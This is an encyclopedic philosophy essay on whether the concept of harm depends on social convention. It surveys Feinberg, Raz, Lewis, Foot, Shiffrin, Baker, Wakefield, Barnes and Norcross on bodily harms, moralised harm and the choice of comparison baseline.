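# Whether the concept of harm depends on human social convention

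## What the question asks: harm, interference and convention

In moral philosophy and law, a harm is roughly a setback to someone's interests or well-being. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others, and liberals have relied on this "harm principle" ever since in thinking about crime, speech and toleration. Mill wanted the principle to restrain majorities, and it would lose much of its point if majorities could decide what harm is. Yet many of the things people complain of, such as theft and broken promises, make sense only where people already share rules about owning and promising. Philosophers therefore disagree about how much of harm comes from social convention, and how much of it someone could identify knowing only the facts about bodies, minds and causes.

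### Harm and interference

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the most influential modern account of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984), which distinguishes three senses of the word. Cohen's *Harm* (2018), which defends a view close to Feinberg's, sets them out. The first is damage, as when a vandal harms a window, though Feinberg thought this sense derivative because the vandal also harms the window's owner. The second is setting back someone's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in. The third is wronging someone, that is, treating them unjustly. Feinberg wanted the harm principle to cover only setbacks to interests that are also wrongs. He imagined someone so frail that a sneeze could knock him over. The fall would set back his interests, but the sneezer would not have wronged him, and nobody thinks the state should prohibit sneezing.

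Pain is a poor guide to harm. A hard workout is painful but may do a person good, and a man who quietly blocks a colleague's unexpected raise sets back her interests even though she feels no pain (an example adapted from Cohen).

Calling something a setback requires a point of comparison. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, describes the usual view, the counterfactual comparative account, on which something that happens to people harms them exactly when they would have been better off without it. Zhou defends a rival account, on which the event must cause the person to be worse off. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) counts five serious objections to the usual account, and the choice of comparison point, or baseline, has become a separate dispute. The counterfactual comparative account does not mention convention. It depends on facts about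 how well a life goes and what would have happened otherwise. Convention may still be relevant to whether someone is "better off", if some of what makes a life go well is itself conventional.

A person interferes with another by intruding on them, their choices or what is theirs, whether or not this leaves them worse off. Harm can occur without interference. In an early article Feinberg observed that only human beings can "invade" an interest, though an earthquake or a plague obviously does enormous harm in the ordinary sense. Interference can also occur without harm. Suppose a stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is away, sits in the kitchen for ten minutes, disturbs nothing and leaves, and the owner never finds out. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) reviews the case made by critics of the harm principle, who hold that such a "harmless trespass" is plainly impermissible and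 that the principle cannot explain why. *Beyond the Harm Principle* recommends replacing the principle with individual sovereignty, each person's authority over their own body and mind.

Cohen would not accept that the trespass is harmless. On his account, someone who walks into his home and starts an unwanted speech sets back his interest in controlling what happens there, and so harms him, if only trivially. The same should be true of the silent visitor in the kitchen. This defends the harm principle, but it brings convention into the account of harm through the choice of interests. Those interests now include control over one's own home, and rules of property settle whose home it is. Hume, for one, thought those rules were entirely conventional.

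### Harm as a moralised concept

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought the concept of harm depends on morality. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes him describing harm as "a normative concept acquiring its specific meaning from the moral theory" around it. Raz thought it a mistake to compare people only with how they were before, because one can also harm people by withholding what they are due. In such cases, he thought, the right comparison is with how well off they ought to be. On this view, a parent who never sends a child to school can harm the child without leaving the child worse off than last year. Philosophers call such a concept moralised because nobody can apply it without first judging what is right, or who has a claim to what.

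If we must know what people are due before we can say what harms them, then, as Tahzib argues, harm cannot explain people's rights, because the theory of what they are due already does. The harm principle could also justify a very wide range of policies. Tahzib imagines a government that claims a duty to suppress heresy because its subjects have an interest in salvation. On Raz's pattern of argument, suppressing heresy would count as preventing harm. Tahzib responds by requiring the moral theory used to define harm to be at least minimally plausible. This seems right, but what the principle permits then depends entirely on that theory. Others, including Anna Folland, define harm without moral premises, for instance by a counterfactual comparison between how well off someone is and how well off they would otherwise have been.

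An account of harm can be moralised without being conventional. A Kantian who thinks that duties follow from reason alone could agree with everything Raz wrote about harm and give convention no role. Raz's view makes harm conventional only if the moral theory it relies on is conventional, or if that theory assigns entitlements that are. An account with no moral premises can also give convention a role, if it counts money or social standing among the things that make someone better off.

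### Lewis, Hume and Bicchieri on what people do together

"Convention" needs the same care. In philosophy the main reference point is David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes the book and the work that followed from it as arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), A and B want to have dinner together and can each go to one of two restaurants. They don't care which, as long as they meet. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

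| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two good outcomes, and nothing about the restaurants favours one over the other. But once both expect Luigi's, neither can gain by going elsewhere alone: the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Lewis built his definition on this structure. Take a regularity R in how the members of some population behave in a situation that keeps coming up. R is a convention if these five things hold:

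1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants conformity to R to be complete, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. There is an alternative, R′, that nobody could follow at the same time as R, and everyone would want conformity to R′ to be complete on the same proviso.

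All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone".

If A and B always meet at Luigi's, then Fabio's is their R′. The fifth clause matters most for harm, because it requires that a convention could have been otherwise. Everybody breathes, but breathing is not a convention, because no alternative would have served as well.

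Critics have disputed nearly every part of this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Tyler Burge's example of an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, which suggests that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has alternatives. If Burge is right, a society could sincerely mistake a conventional harm for a natural one, and asking its members would not settle which it was. Cailin O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees and that almost everything is at least a little conventional. Robert Sugden points out that conventions of possession don't fit the fourth clause, because someone who fights to keep what he holds would much rather others gave way than fought too.

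Hume, whose work Lewis built on, had a looser idea of convention. His example is two men rowing a boat, who fall into time without promising anything because each sees that he benefits from rowing if the other does. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume called justice, by which he mostly meant respect for property and the keeping of promises, an artificial virtue. People approve of it only because they have built up a scheme of rules that serves them all, whereas kindness to one's own child needs no such scheme. Hume differs from Lewis in holding that the rules of justice, though artificial, are not arbitrary. Something can be artificial in Hume's sense and still appear in every lasting society, because no society could manage without some version of it.

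Social norms differ from both. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), holds that people follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it, perhaps with disapproval or punishment for those who don't. Driving on the right requires only the first belief, since a driver who breaks the rule is likely to get hurt himself. Queueing also requires the second, because a person who pushes in gets served sooner and the disapproval of the people behind him helps deter him.

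### Four claims about harm and convention

Given these distinctions, "harm depends on convention" can mean at least four things, and accepting some of them concedes much more than accepting others.

The claim that harm depends on convention may be a claim about the word "harm". It is true but trivial that English speakers could have used another sound for harm, or applied the word to a different range of things. W. V. Quine pointed out, in discussing logic, that convention explains why the sentence "everything is identical to itself" means what it does, but the sentence is true because everything is identical to itself. Likewise, a convention of English helps give "a broken leg is a harm" its meaning, but the sentence is true because of facts about broken legs.

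The claim that harm depends on convention may be a claim about causes. In the United States people drive on the right, so someone who drives on the left will probably meet an oncoming car, and a passenger may break a leg. The convention helps explain why driving on the left is deadly there and safe in Britain, but it doesn't explain why a broken leg is bad for the person who has it. The injury, the pain and the months of limping would be the same under either rule. This is causal dependence on convention, and even a firm believer in natural harms can fully accept it.

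A more serious claim is that a convention is part of what makes something a harm. Under familiar rules of property, the stranger in the kitchen has intruded. If people there instead treated empty houses as open to anyone passing, he could walk through the same door and sit on the same chair for the same ten minutes without intruding on anybody. The dependence is constitutive because the convention is part of what makes his visit an intrusion, not a cause of some separate damage.

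The boldest claim is relativism, which holds that what is truly harmful varies from society to society, and that there is no further fact for two societies to disagree about. Gilbert Harman held a similar view about morality in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to separate relativism from constitutive dependence, though people often treat the first as a natural consequence of the second. The conventions of my society may make it the case that I own my house, but it is then simply true that I own it, not just true relative to my society. A visitor from a country without private houses would have to agree that a burglar had taken something of mine, even if she thought our rules foolish.

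Disagreement about harm does not establish relativism either, because one side may be wrong even when the disagreement persists. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* reports the view that harm is so value-laden that people with different values can never generally agree on what is harmful. Cohen has a fair answer to such worries. People may argue about whole classes of harm and still agree on particular cases, such as one person stabbing another, and they can reason from those to the harder ones.

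### Changing only the convention

We can test for constitutive dependence by holding people's bodies, experiences and preferences fixed, changing the convention, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The verdict on the broken leg stays the same, but the verdict on whether the stranger in the kitchen interferes with the owner changes. Whether the verdict on harm changes too depends on one's account of harm. It does for Cohen, who counts control of one's home among a person's interests, but not on a counterfactual account based only on how the owner's life goes, since the stranger leaves the owner no worse off under either convention.

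It is difficult to hold the other things fixed, because conventions change what people expect, and expectations change what people feel and want. If someone pushes in front of a woman and she waits four extra minutes, she is angry because she expected a queue. Without the practice of queueing, she would be much less angry. On Lewis's definition, a convention partly *consists* of expectations and preferences, so nobody could swap one convention for another while leaving every expectation and preference in the population unchanged.

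A workable version holds only the affected person fixed and varies what everyone else does and expects. Lewis's "almost everyone" allows for someone who doesn't share the convention. This could be a foreigner in the shop who has never heard of queueing and supposes that whoever reaches the counter first gets served. Another customer pushes past him. He waits the same four minutes as he would in a crowded bar and minds no more than he would there. Has the other customer wronged him? Anyone who answers yes thinks the local practice gave him a claim to be served in turn, whatever he believed or felt, and that is constitutive dependence. Anyone who answers no probably thinks queue-jumping is bad because it upsets people who were counting on the queue, which puts it closer to the rule of the road. On Feinberg's distinction between setbacks and wrongs, the four-minute wait is a small setback under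 any convention, and the only open question is whether the foreigner was wronged.

*Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2023) claims that a person's social location (race, gender, class and the roles that go with them) is often relevant to whether and how something harms them. The same caution applies here, because the claim is plausible but fits both kinds of dependence. Social location may be a cause of harm, as when an act does more damage to someone whom society has already left exposed. Or it may be part of what makes the act a harm. We could tell the two apart only in a case where the effects on the person stay the same while their social location varies.

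### Conventions that fill in moral principles

*Limited Conventions about Morals* (Ferreira 2017) describes a role for convention between supplying the moral verdict and having no part in it. Ferreira takes moral principles as given and notes that they often rule out some options but leave several standing. This isn't a problem when a person acts alone. But when the best choice depends on what other people do, and a person can't tell from the principles which of the remaining options others will pick, the principles aren't enough to show that person what to do. A community that settles on a regular answer to such a problem has a convention in Lewis's sense. Ferreira calls it a limited convention because the principles have already limited the choice.

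Countries set the age of majority anywhere from 15 to 21. People widely agree that we become fit for adult responsibilities somewhere in that range, but no principle determines the exact age. Wedding lists are a more everyday example. Guests ought to give a young couple something useful, such as a bread-maker, but once another guest has marked the bread-maker off the list, giving a second one is wrong. Ferreira argues that it is wrong because it frustrates, for no good reason, people who have planned around the arrangement and were entitled to do so.

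On the test, the verdict on a particular act changes with the convention, but the principle behind it (help the couple, don't let down people who depend on you) stays the same. A defender of natural or universal harms can therefore consistently accept a lot of local variation. The test doesn't explain where the principles come from, since Ferreira assumes them, so it gives no reason to reject the view that they are conventional too.

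Another difficulty is deciding which conventions bind people. The legal philosopher Mark Murphy argues that an arrangement may coordinate people well without obliging anyone to follow it. Treating the husband as head of the household coordinated families for centuries, and few philosophers now think that wives were bound by it. Ferreira replies that a convention, unlike a merely promising scheme, is already in operation, so a person who refuses to take part spoils the only scheme there is. That reply alone would imply that many wives were bound, because in many places the husband's authority was already in operation. Ferreira therefore adds that society needs no general rule, since each household can settle its own affairs, and that a general rule is one of the ways in which the harms of making women subservient to men come about. This last point relies on a judgement about harm that plainly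 did not come from the convention itself.

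## Pain, injury and need: harms that seem to hold in every society

Philosophers who think that some harms do not depend on convention usually start with bodily harms, such as a broken leg or hunger. These can happen in any society, and they seem to be bad for people in much the same way everywhere. There are several quite different theories of why.

### Foot on injury

The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the classic argument in "Moral Beliefs" (1959). Her opponents held that a speaker's attitude makes a judgement a moral one, so that in principle someone could call anything good or bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts, Foot replied by comparing "good" with pride. A man can be proud of his pumpkin if he thinks it has won a prize, but not after he learns that somebody else's won. Nor can he be proud of laying one hand on the other three times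 in an hour without some special background, such as a stroke that made this hard. In the same way, someone who announces a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour makes a moral judgement only if he connects the clasping with some human good or harm.

If moral judgements depend on harm in this way, harm can't just be whatever people disapprove of. Foot's model was physical injury, which she understood as a change that stops some part of the body from working properly. People need their hands, eyes and legs for almost anything they might want to do, so Foot concluded that everyone has a reason to avoid injury. A conscript who shoots himself in the foot to get away from the front still has that reason, since he would rather have got away unhurt, but he has a stronger reason to leave.

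Nothing in this argument refers to what other people do or expect. A hand with severed tendons cannot grip, whatever a society's conventions are. The step from lost function to harm is less secure, because it assumes that the person has purposes that require a hand. Foot thought that general facts about human life guaranteed such purposes, and they very nearly do for hands and eyes, though not for a little toe.

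Foot also argued that people need justice and the other virtues as much as they need their limbs. She gave up this claim in 1972, when she compared moral rules with rules of etiquette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Foot never thought morality was merely conventional, though some readers took the comparison that way. Her change of mind left her argument about injury intact, because she still held that facts about human life determine the content of morality and that people have reason to look after their own interests whatever they desire.

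Much later, in *Natural goodness* (2001), Foot gave the argument a broader basis. An oak with weak, shallow roots is defective because of how oaks live, regardless of anyone's attitude to oaks. Foot thought that moral judgements about people are of the same kind. Voorhoeve, who interviewed her about the book in 2002, describes its subject as a form of evaluation that applies only to living things. Foot drew on her student Michael Thompson, who argued that we cannot describe an animal as eating without some idea of what normally nourishes its kind. Without that idea, we would only see it taking in material that happened to keep it alive.

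On this view, whether a hand is defective does not depend on convention, but science could not establish that it is defective without making an evaluation. If Thompson is right, anyone who recognises an organism is already applying norms to it. A natural defect also need not be a harm. Foot accepted that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but she did not think that choosing to have none is one. A man who never wants children may be no worse off for being infertile.

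### Interests that nearly everyone has

Feinberg arrived at much the same harms without a theory of what makes a good specimen. He separated people's ulterior aims, such as building a dream house or solving a scientific problem, from their welfare interests, which are the things nearly everyone needs whatever their aims are. His list includes:

- staying alive for a foreseeable time, with physical health and security
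- a minimum of intellectual ability and emotional stability
- friendship and company
- a minimum of money and reasonable living conditions
- freedom from pain, grotesque disfigurement, groundless anxiety and unwarranted coercion

In an essay on euthanasia, Foot gives her own, more everyday list of basic human goods, which includes being able to satisfy one's hunger, having the support of a family or community, and being able to lie down to rest at night.

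People need health, some money, and freedom from pain, disfigurement and unwarranted coercion to pursue almost anything else, so losing any of these is bad for people with very different plans. But something can be needed everywhere and still be conventional, as Hume's account of property suggests. Money is a convention by any definition, although the hunger of someone who has none is not. How much a scar disfigures a face depends partly on what the people looking at it are used to. Calling coercion "unwarranted" requires a prior moral judgment about what would warrant it. Health and freedom from pain best support the claim that some harms do not depend on convention at all.

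### A condition at odds with the will

A surgeon may break an unconscious patient's arm if that is the only way to save her from something worse, but may not break a healthy patient's arm without asking her, even to give her some great benefit. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, thinks the usual accounts of harm can't explain this difference, because they treat harm and benefit as moves down and up the same scale. She defines harm without any comparison, as a condition so foreign to a person that it produces a substantial clash or severe gulf between the condition and the person's will.

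On Shiffrin's account, storms, avalanches and ordinary diseases can harm people, even the diseases everybody gets. An amputation that saves a patient's life is still a harm. The surgeon was right to do it, but the patient now needs pain relief and a prosthetic leg, and harms give us reasons to meet such needs. Shiffrin also counts pain as a harm. Raz and Judith Jarvis Thomson both deny this, though they accept that pain gives people the same sort of reason to act. Their reasons for denying it have nothing to do with convention.

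Michael Rabenberg (2015), in a paper also called *Harm*, objects that mice probably have no will and can certainly suffer harm. Shiffrin replies that damage to plants and insects is harm in an extended sense, and that she is looking for the notion that matters most in moral theory. Rabenberg is unconvinced, since killing and maiming are central cases of harm and happen to mice as well as to people. He adds that breaking the arm of someone so severely depressed that he wants nothing would harm him without clashing with his will. A person's will can also be thwarted without harm, as when a mother orders her child out of the mud.

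These cases suggest that the will is a poor basis for explaining harms that hold in every society. Upbringing also shapes people's wills. Shiffrin allows that a severe loss of position can harm someone whose self-conception and expectations depended on it, so a disgraced courtier may suffer a harm that a hermit couldn't. On her account, convention can affect what harms people by shaping what they identify with. A bodily account would have to explain the harm of the broken arm by what happened to the arm.

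### Needs that people cannot give up

In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) offer such an account to solve what they call the scope problem. If taking offence counts as suffering harm, the harm principle gives a liberal state a reason to suppress almost any opinion. A definition of harm therefore has to exclude offence while covering everything that clearly is harm.

McLeod and colleagues base their definition on absolute needs. A person needs something absolutely if they need it and cannot give up that need. A man planning a murder can stop needing a weapon by dropping the plan, but a hunger striker still needs food while refusing it. People can also be wrong about what they need, as they often are about their diet. McLeod and colleagues hold that a statement of need describes how a living thing depends on something and is not itself a value judgement. We can know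 what an animal needs to survive without deciding whether its life is worth living.

On their account, one party harms another by causing or prolonging either of these:

1. Damage to the other's body that removes, suspends or diminishes a power to meet its needs, or prevents such a power from developing.
2. Surroundings that interfere with the development or full exercise of those powers. For human beings this includes the powers to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life, which McLeod and colleagues take from John Rawls.

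A broken tooth harms a jaguar because jaguars hunt with their teeth. Captivity typically harms a jaguar because it cannot hunt, even though it may eat more regularly than a wild one. Neither of these kinds of harm includes offence. An act can harm someone who never learns of it, but people take offence only when they judge an act against their own view of how others should behave. Those views vary between societies, so a definition of harm that excludes offence also excludes much of what convention might contribute.

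One awkward result of the account is that a mild, brief pain is not a harm, because it needn't impair any power to meet a need. Sexual assault is a harder case. In a note, McLeod and colleagues count it as harmful because it damages the victim's capacities or affronts the victim's status as a person. But when they argue against expansive definitions, they claim that disrespect for someone's status is not in itself a harm. If a man sexually assaults an unconscious woman and leaves no injury and no memory, their definition seems to count this as a harm only if such disrespect is enough. They also accept that what people need as citizens depends partly on the society they live in, so only the biological core of their account is universal.

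### Amputation as a punishment

In the McGill Law Journal in 2011, the legal scholar Dennis Baker offered some evidence that people everywhere agree about the biological core of harm. Some countries punish thieves by cutting off a hand. In his view, courts use amputation as a punishment because everyone already considers it bad, and he knew of no state that used it as a reward. People do disagree about whether the punishment is proportionate or humane. Similarly, captors torture a prisoner for information because torture is bad for him, whereas a bribe offers him something he wants.

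Baker used the term "primitive" for gross physical harms such as starvation, blinding, amputation and torture. Biology and medicine can explain what is bad about them. He contrasted them with conventional harms, such as a scratch on an expensive car, which make sense only given a society's norms.

The use of a harm as a punishment doesn't show which of the two groups it belongs to. Armies, for example, punish officers by stripping them of rank, which works only because soldiers care about rank. The important claim is that *no* society is indifferent to the loss of a hand, and Baker supports it with general knowledge rather than a survey. Some apparent exceptions do fit his argument. Dani women in highland New Guinea traditionally gave up a finger joint when a relative died, but a sacrifice is meaningful only if the person gives up something that matters to them.

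Baker thought that people could show amputation to be harmful only by the deep and widely shared standards of human societies, among which he included the findings of science. He did not conclude that amputation is objectively harmful in the moral sense, meaning bad for everyone at all times, whatever anyone thinks.

Baker argues that human beings always reason from inside some society and cannot check their standards against a truth beyond it. This means they might be mistaken about harm, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing to be mistaken about. The same argument would also count against the medical knowledge he relies on. He notes that courts once convicted women of witchcraft and that people now know better, which would be a strange thing to say if shared belief were enough to make something harmful.

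Baker also argued that nothing is bad unless human beings conceive of it as bad. If a snake killed an elephant in a world without people, he says, the death would still occur, but calling it harm relies on a human idea. Baker conflates two ways of depending on minds. The concept of harm depends on someone having it, but so does the concept of death, and elephants died before anyone had that concept. The elephant's pain depends on the elephant's own mind. Neither kind of dependence involves a convention. On Lewis's definition, a convention must have an alternative that would have worked as well, and people could not have agreed to enjoy amputation instead.

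Baker's remaining argument is about blame. Wrongdoing requires someone who acts intentionally or recklessly, and he thinks societies developed the idea of culpability to deal with conflicts between their members. This may be true of wrongs, but Baker also says that the snake harms the elephant without wronging it, so he needs a notion of harm that doesn't depend on culpability.

Baker's denial is more convincing as a warning about what agreement can prove. Perhaps everyone recoils from amputation because evolution gave everyone the same aversion, and they would still recoil if there were no moral truths. The fact that everyone minds losing a hand shows that cutting one off is wrong only if we add a moral premise, and biology doesn't provide one. Baker can therefore deny that his evidence establishes an objective moral standard. But he has not shown that the harm of losing a hand is conventional,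 and he says himself that primitive harms do not rely on convention.

### Wakefield and the standards of a culture

One of the best-known accounts of mental disorder makes harm depend on culture, even though medicine seems an obvious place to find harms that don't depend on convention. Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction is a biological failure, in which some mechanism in the person doesn't do what it evolved to do. Harm is a matter of values, and Wakefield judges it by the standards of the person's culture.

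Wakefield's example is a brain dysfunction that prevents someone from learning to read. It does a great deal of harm in a literate society but none in a society without writing, so he does not count it as a disorder there. If he is right about harm in general, it is doubtful that the listed bodily harms hold in every society, because biology would determine only what counts as a dysfunction, and each culture would decide which dysfunctions were harmful.

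The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines disease without any value judgment, as a departure from normal biological function, whether or not it harms anyone. This keeps the concept of disease from varying with culture, but because the definition leaves out harm, it doesn't show whether the concept of harm varies.

A better reply is that the reading example shows only that harm can depend causally on convention, as in the accident on the wrong side of the road. Writing is a conventional practice, and a society that relies on it shuts non-readers out of work and information, which is bad for them. No such exclusion occurs where nobody reads. Wakefield's definition goes further, because it makes a culture's standards part of what determines whether someone is harmed. To test that, we need a case in which the effects on the person stay the same and only the standards change. Suppose that a dysfunction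 leaves a woman miserable and silent, and that her society prizes silence in wives and attaches no importance to their misery. By its standards she has not been harmed. It seems much more plausible that her society is wrong about her, and a doctor from elsewhere would not have to change his mind about her misery after learning the local customs.

Wakefield could answer that he was defining disorder, a concept that helps a society decide whom to treat, and not harm as such. That may be a good reason to consult a society's values when writing a diagnostic manual. But then his analysis does not support the view that severe suffering is harmful only where people think it is.

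### Barnes on disability

Elizabeth Barnes's challenge is harder to answer, because she questions whether bodily differences of the kind Foot had in mind make people worse off at all. *The Minority Body* (2016) argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", which makes someone's body unusual but does not by itself make their life worse on the whole. Barnes compares it with being gay, which can make life much harder in a hostile society without being a misfortune in itself. Much of the hardship of disability likewise comes from stairs, prejudice and workplaces that suit other bodies. Barnes allows that a disability can be bad in particular respects, and that some of these disadvantages would remain in a perfectly fair society.

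In the nineteenth century, both deaf and hearing people on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, used sign language. Shiffrin suggests that deafness may not have been a harm there, or may have been a much smaller one, depending on whether missing music is a harm or only the lack of a benefit. Deaf islanders were physically no different from deaf people elsewhere, but their neighbours' use of sign language spared them the isolation that others often suffered. Isolation is bad for people in either place, so the convention again works as a cause, by changing whether deafness leads to isolation.

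Barnes relies heavily on the testimony of disabled people, who often say they do not regard their disability as a misfortune. Critics reply that people adapt to bad circumstances and lower their expectations. Barnes answers that this objection is circular, because critics must already assume that disability is bad to treat contentment with it as a sign of lowered expectations. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show that such testimony is always reliable.

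Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that if disability is a mere difference, it is hard to explain why causing it is wrong. For an adult, part of the answer is the difficulty of adjusting. A pianist who loses a hand has to rebuild her life, even if her new life is just as good. A newborn has no such life to rebuild, yet blinding one seems monstrous. Barnes says that people should not make drastic changes to one another's lives without good reason, even when nobody ends up worse off. This explains why blinding the baby is wrong, but it treats the wrong as interference rather than harm. Anyone who thinks the baby has also suffered a grave harm will find the answer incomplete.

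Having a condition is different from being injured. Rabenberg suggests that "being harmed" describes an event, not a state. He imagines a man who has lost an arm and magically receives a replacement that aches and often goes numb. The man now has a poor arm, but giving it to him did not harm him. Similarly, a person born with one hand need not have suffered any harm, unlike a person who loses a hand in a machine.

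Philosophers disagree about when a painful condition counts as a harm. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, describes a patient who has had a painful condition since birth and has never been better off, and concludes that she is still in a harmed state. McLeod and colleagues, supposing that the condition is genetic, reply that it is not itself a harm, although the episodes of pain may be harms if they impair her ability to meet her needs. Both sides can agree that the pain is bad for her without claiming that every unusual body is harmed.

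### Which bodily harms survive

Severe pain that someone wants to stop and can't is about as clear a case of harm as there is in any society. Torture hurts its victim whatever the local customs are, Barnes does not deny that pain is bad, and the example of the miserable wife suggests that a culture's approval does not make suffering harmless. Other cases of pain are less clear, because people can accept it for the sake of something else, as Dani mourners did, and a few seek it out.

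Starvation, thirst and suffocation are also harms in any society. No society can enable its members to live without food, water or air, although societies influence who goes short of them. Wakefield's example, in which an inability to read is harmless in a society without writing, gives no reason to doubt these harms, because no change in a society's practices would make starvation harmless. Barnes's argument doesn't apply to them either, because ramps and a shared language can't make up for a lack of oxygen.

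Injuries that destroy a function, such as blinding and amputation, are harms in every society at the time they happen. The victim loses an ability she was using, usually in great pain, and that loss does not depend on convention. How much worse her life is afterwards depends a good deal on her surroundings. A shepherd who loses a leg on a mountain has suffered the same injury as a man who loses one in a city with lifts and good prosthetics, but the shepherd may also lose his living.

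Lasting conditions such as deafness should come off the list, at least as harms in themselves. Some of them cause pain or shorten life, and those effects should stay on it. Disfigurement is the most doubtful of the bodily harms Feinberg lists. A burn that scars someone's face is a harm in any society, but once the scar has healed and no longer hurts, most of the remaining harm depends on how other people react to it and how the person has learned to think of it.

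## The comparison on which a claim of harm rests

A woman who loses a hand in a machine is worse off than she was that morning and worse off than she would have been without the accident. If her employer had taken the guard off the machine, she is also worse off than she had a right to be. All three comparisons give the same result, so we don't need to ask which one makes the accident a harm. In other cases the results differ, and we can't say whether someone is "worse off" until we choose a baseline. Convention could affect that choice even when the person's condition is a plain physical fact.

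### Worse off than before

The simplest baseline is how the person was doing before the act. Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian philosopher, rejects it in *Morality by Degrees* (2020) with the case of a terminally ill patient whose suffering is steadily getting worse. A doctor gives her the best available treatment, which also causes suffering, but less than the untreated illness would have caused. She ends up worse off than before, but the doctor has clearly benefited her. Eggleston (2025) replies to Norcross's arguments in *Some Acts Really Harm*, but agrees with him about this case. This baseline also misses the harm to a child whose parent never sends them to school.

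Norcross and Eggleston both ask about harm all things considered. A parent who holds a child still for a painful injection does some harm by contributing to the pain. But if the vaccine is good for the child, the parent has probably not harmed the child on the whole.

### Three ways of not acting

The patient's case suggests comparing her with how she would have been if the doctor had not treated her. The counterfactual comparative account defines harm by this comparison. Norcross argues that the account only seems to make harm a factual question, because "if the act had not been performed" can mean several things, and the account gives the wrong answer on each reading.

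The comparison might be with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Norcross imagines a scientist with a machine that has a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button in the next thirty seconds, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, and each lower number reduces it a little more, down to button 0, which prevents it completely. The scientist hands the controls to a visitor, who presses 99. The victim would have suffered slightly more if she had done nothing, so on this comparison she has benefited him. Norcross finds that absurd, because she could just as easily have pressed 0.

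It might mean that the agent was never there, but the verdict is the same, because the scientist was about to sit and watch the victim suffer the maximum.

We might instead compare our world with the most similar world in which the act doesn't occur. Norcross's example is a basketball coach with a violent temper who chokes a woman for irritating him. He would have done something worse if he hadn't taken anger-management classes, and in the nearest world where he doesn't choke her, he attacks her more violently. On this reading, he has benefited her by choking her. The crueller someone is, the more of his cruelties will count as benefits, because he would otherwise have done something worse. A very generous person's gifts will likewise tend to count as harms, because he would otherwise have given more.

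Eggleston accepts the argument about the coach but not the one about the buttons. The doctor's case showed that an act can lead to suffering and still benefit the sufferer if it prevents something worse. Pressing 0 would have benefited the victim far more, but it doesn't follow that pressing 99 did him no good. The visitor behaved monstrously, even though she left him slightly better off.

Eggleston also reverses the case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that reduces it slightly, although she could have pressed another that took it all away. If the visitor harmed her victim because she could have left the victim much better off, then Angela must have benefited Vincent because she could have left him much worse off. But Angela plainly did not benefit Vincent, since she only reduced his pleasure.

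Eggleston equally defends comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and comparing it with what would have happened if the agent had been absent. These comparisons can conflict. Suppose a man has been leaning against a door that holds back a flood, and he walks away. The people on the other side are worse off than if he had stayed still, but no worse off than if he had never come. We can't tell from the facts about the water which comparison to use. Many people would want to know whether holding the door was his job, and jobs depend on social convention.

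A baseline of entitlement handles Norcross's cases more easily. The woman had a right not to be attacked, so it doesn't matter what else the coach might have done. The victim of the machine had a claim to complete relief, since the visitor could have provided it without sacrificing anything, and the patient was due the best available treatment and got it. But this baseline makes harm a moralised concept, as it was for Raz, and makes harm depend on convention wherever law or custom settles what people are due.

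### Norcross's father's will

Norcross thinks an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under "the appropriate alternative", and that the conversation in which people discuss the act helps determine which alternative is appropriate. Philosophers call this kind of view contextualism.

In Norcross's example, his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will, he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none of it. If he is telling friends how he had planned to invest the whole estate, the appropriate alternative may be the one in which he gets everything, and it is then true to say that his father harmed him. If they are discussing how badly he treated his father, the appropriate alternative may be the one in which he gets nothing, and it is then true to say that his father benefited him. How the conversation determines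 the alternative may be complicated, but Norcross thinks a major factor is salience, roughly how far the speakers have an alternative consciously in mind.

On this view, the fundamental facts are that an act left someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. There is no fundamental fact that the act harmed that person, but people can still use "harm" as shorthand for such comparisons.

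Eggleston objects that, under contextualism, someone who discussed the same act on two consecutive days could correctly say on the second day that she had called the act a harming the day before, had known all the facts and had spoken truly, but that the act was not a harming. To Eggleston this sounds as false as saying that yesterday's claim that something happened in Colorado was true, although it didn't happen there. He adds that even someone who knew everything about an act and its effects couldn't tell whether yesterday's claim was true without knowing how yesterday's conversation went.

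He also doubts that people could be so wrong about how they use the word "harm". If one person says "the weather here is great" and another says "the weather here is awful", any competent speaker knows that they may be talking about different places. But people generally think that if an act truly counts as harming someone in one conversation, it counts as harming them in every other.

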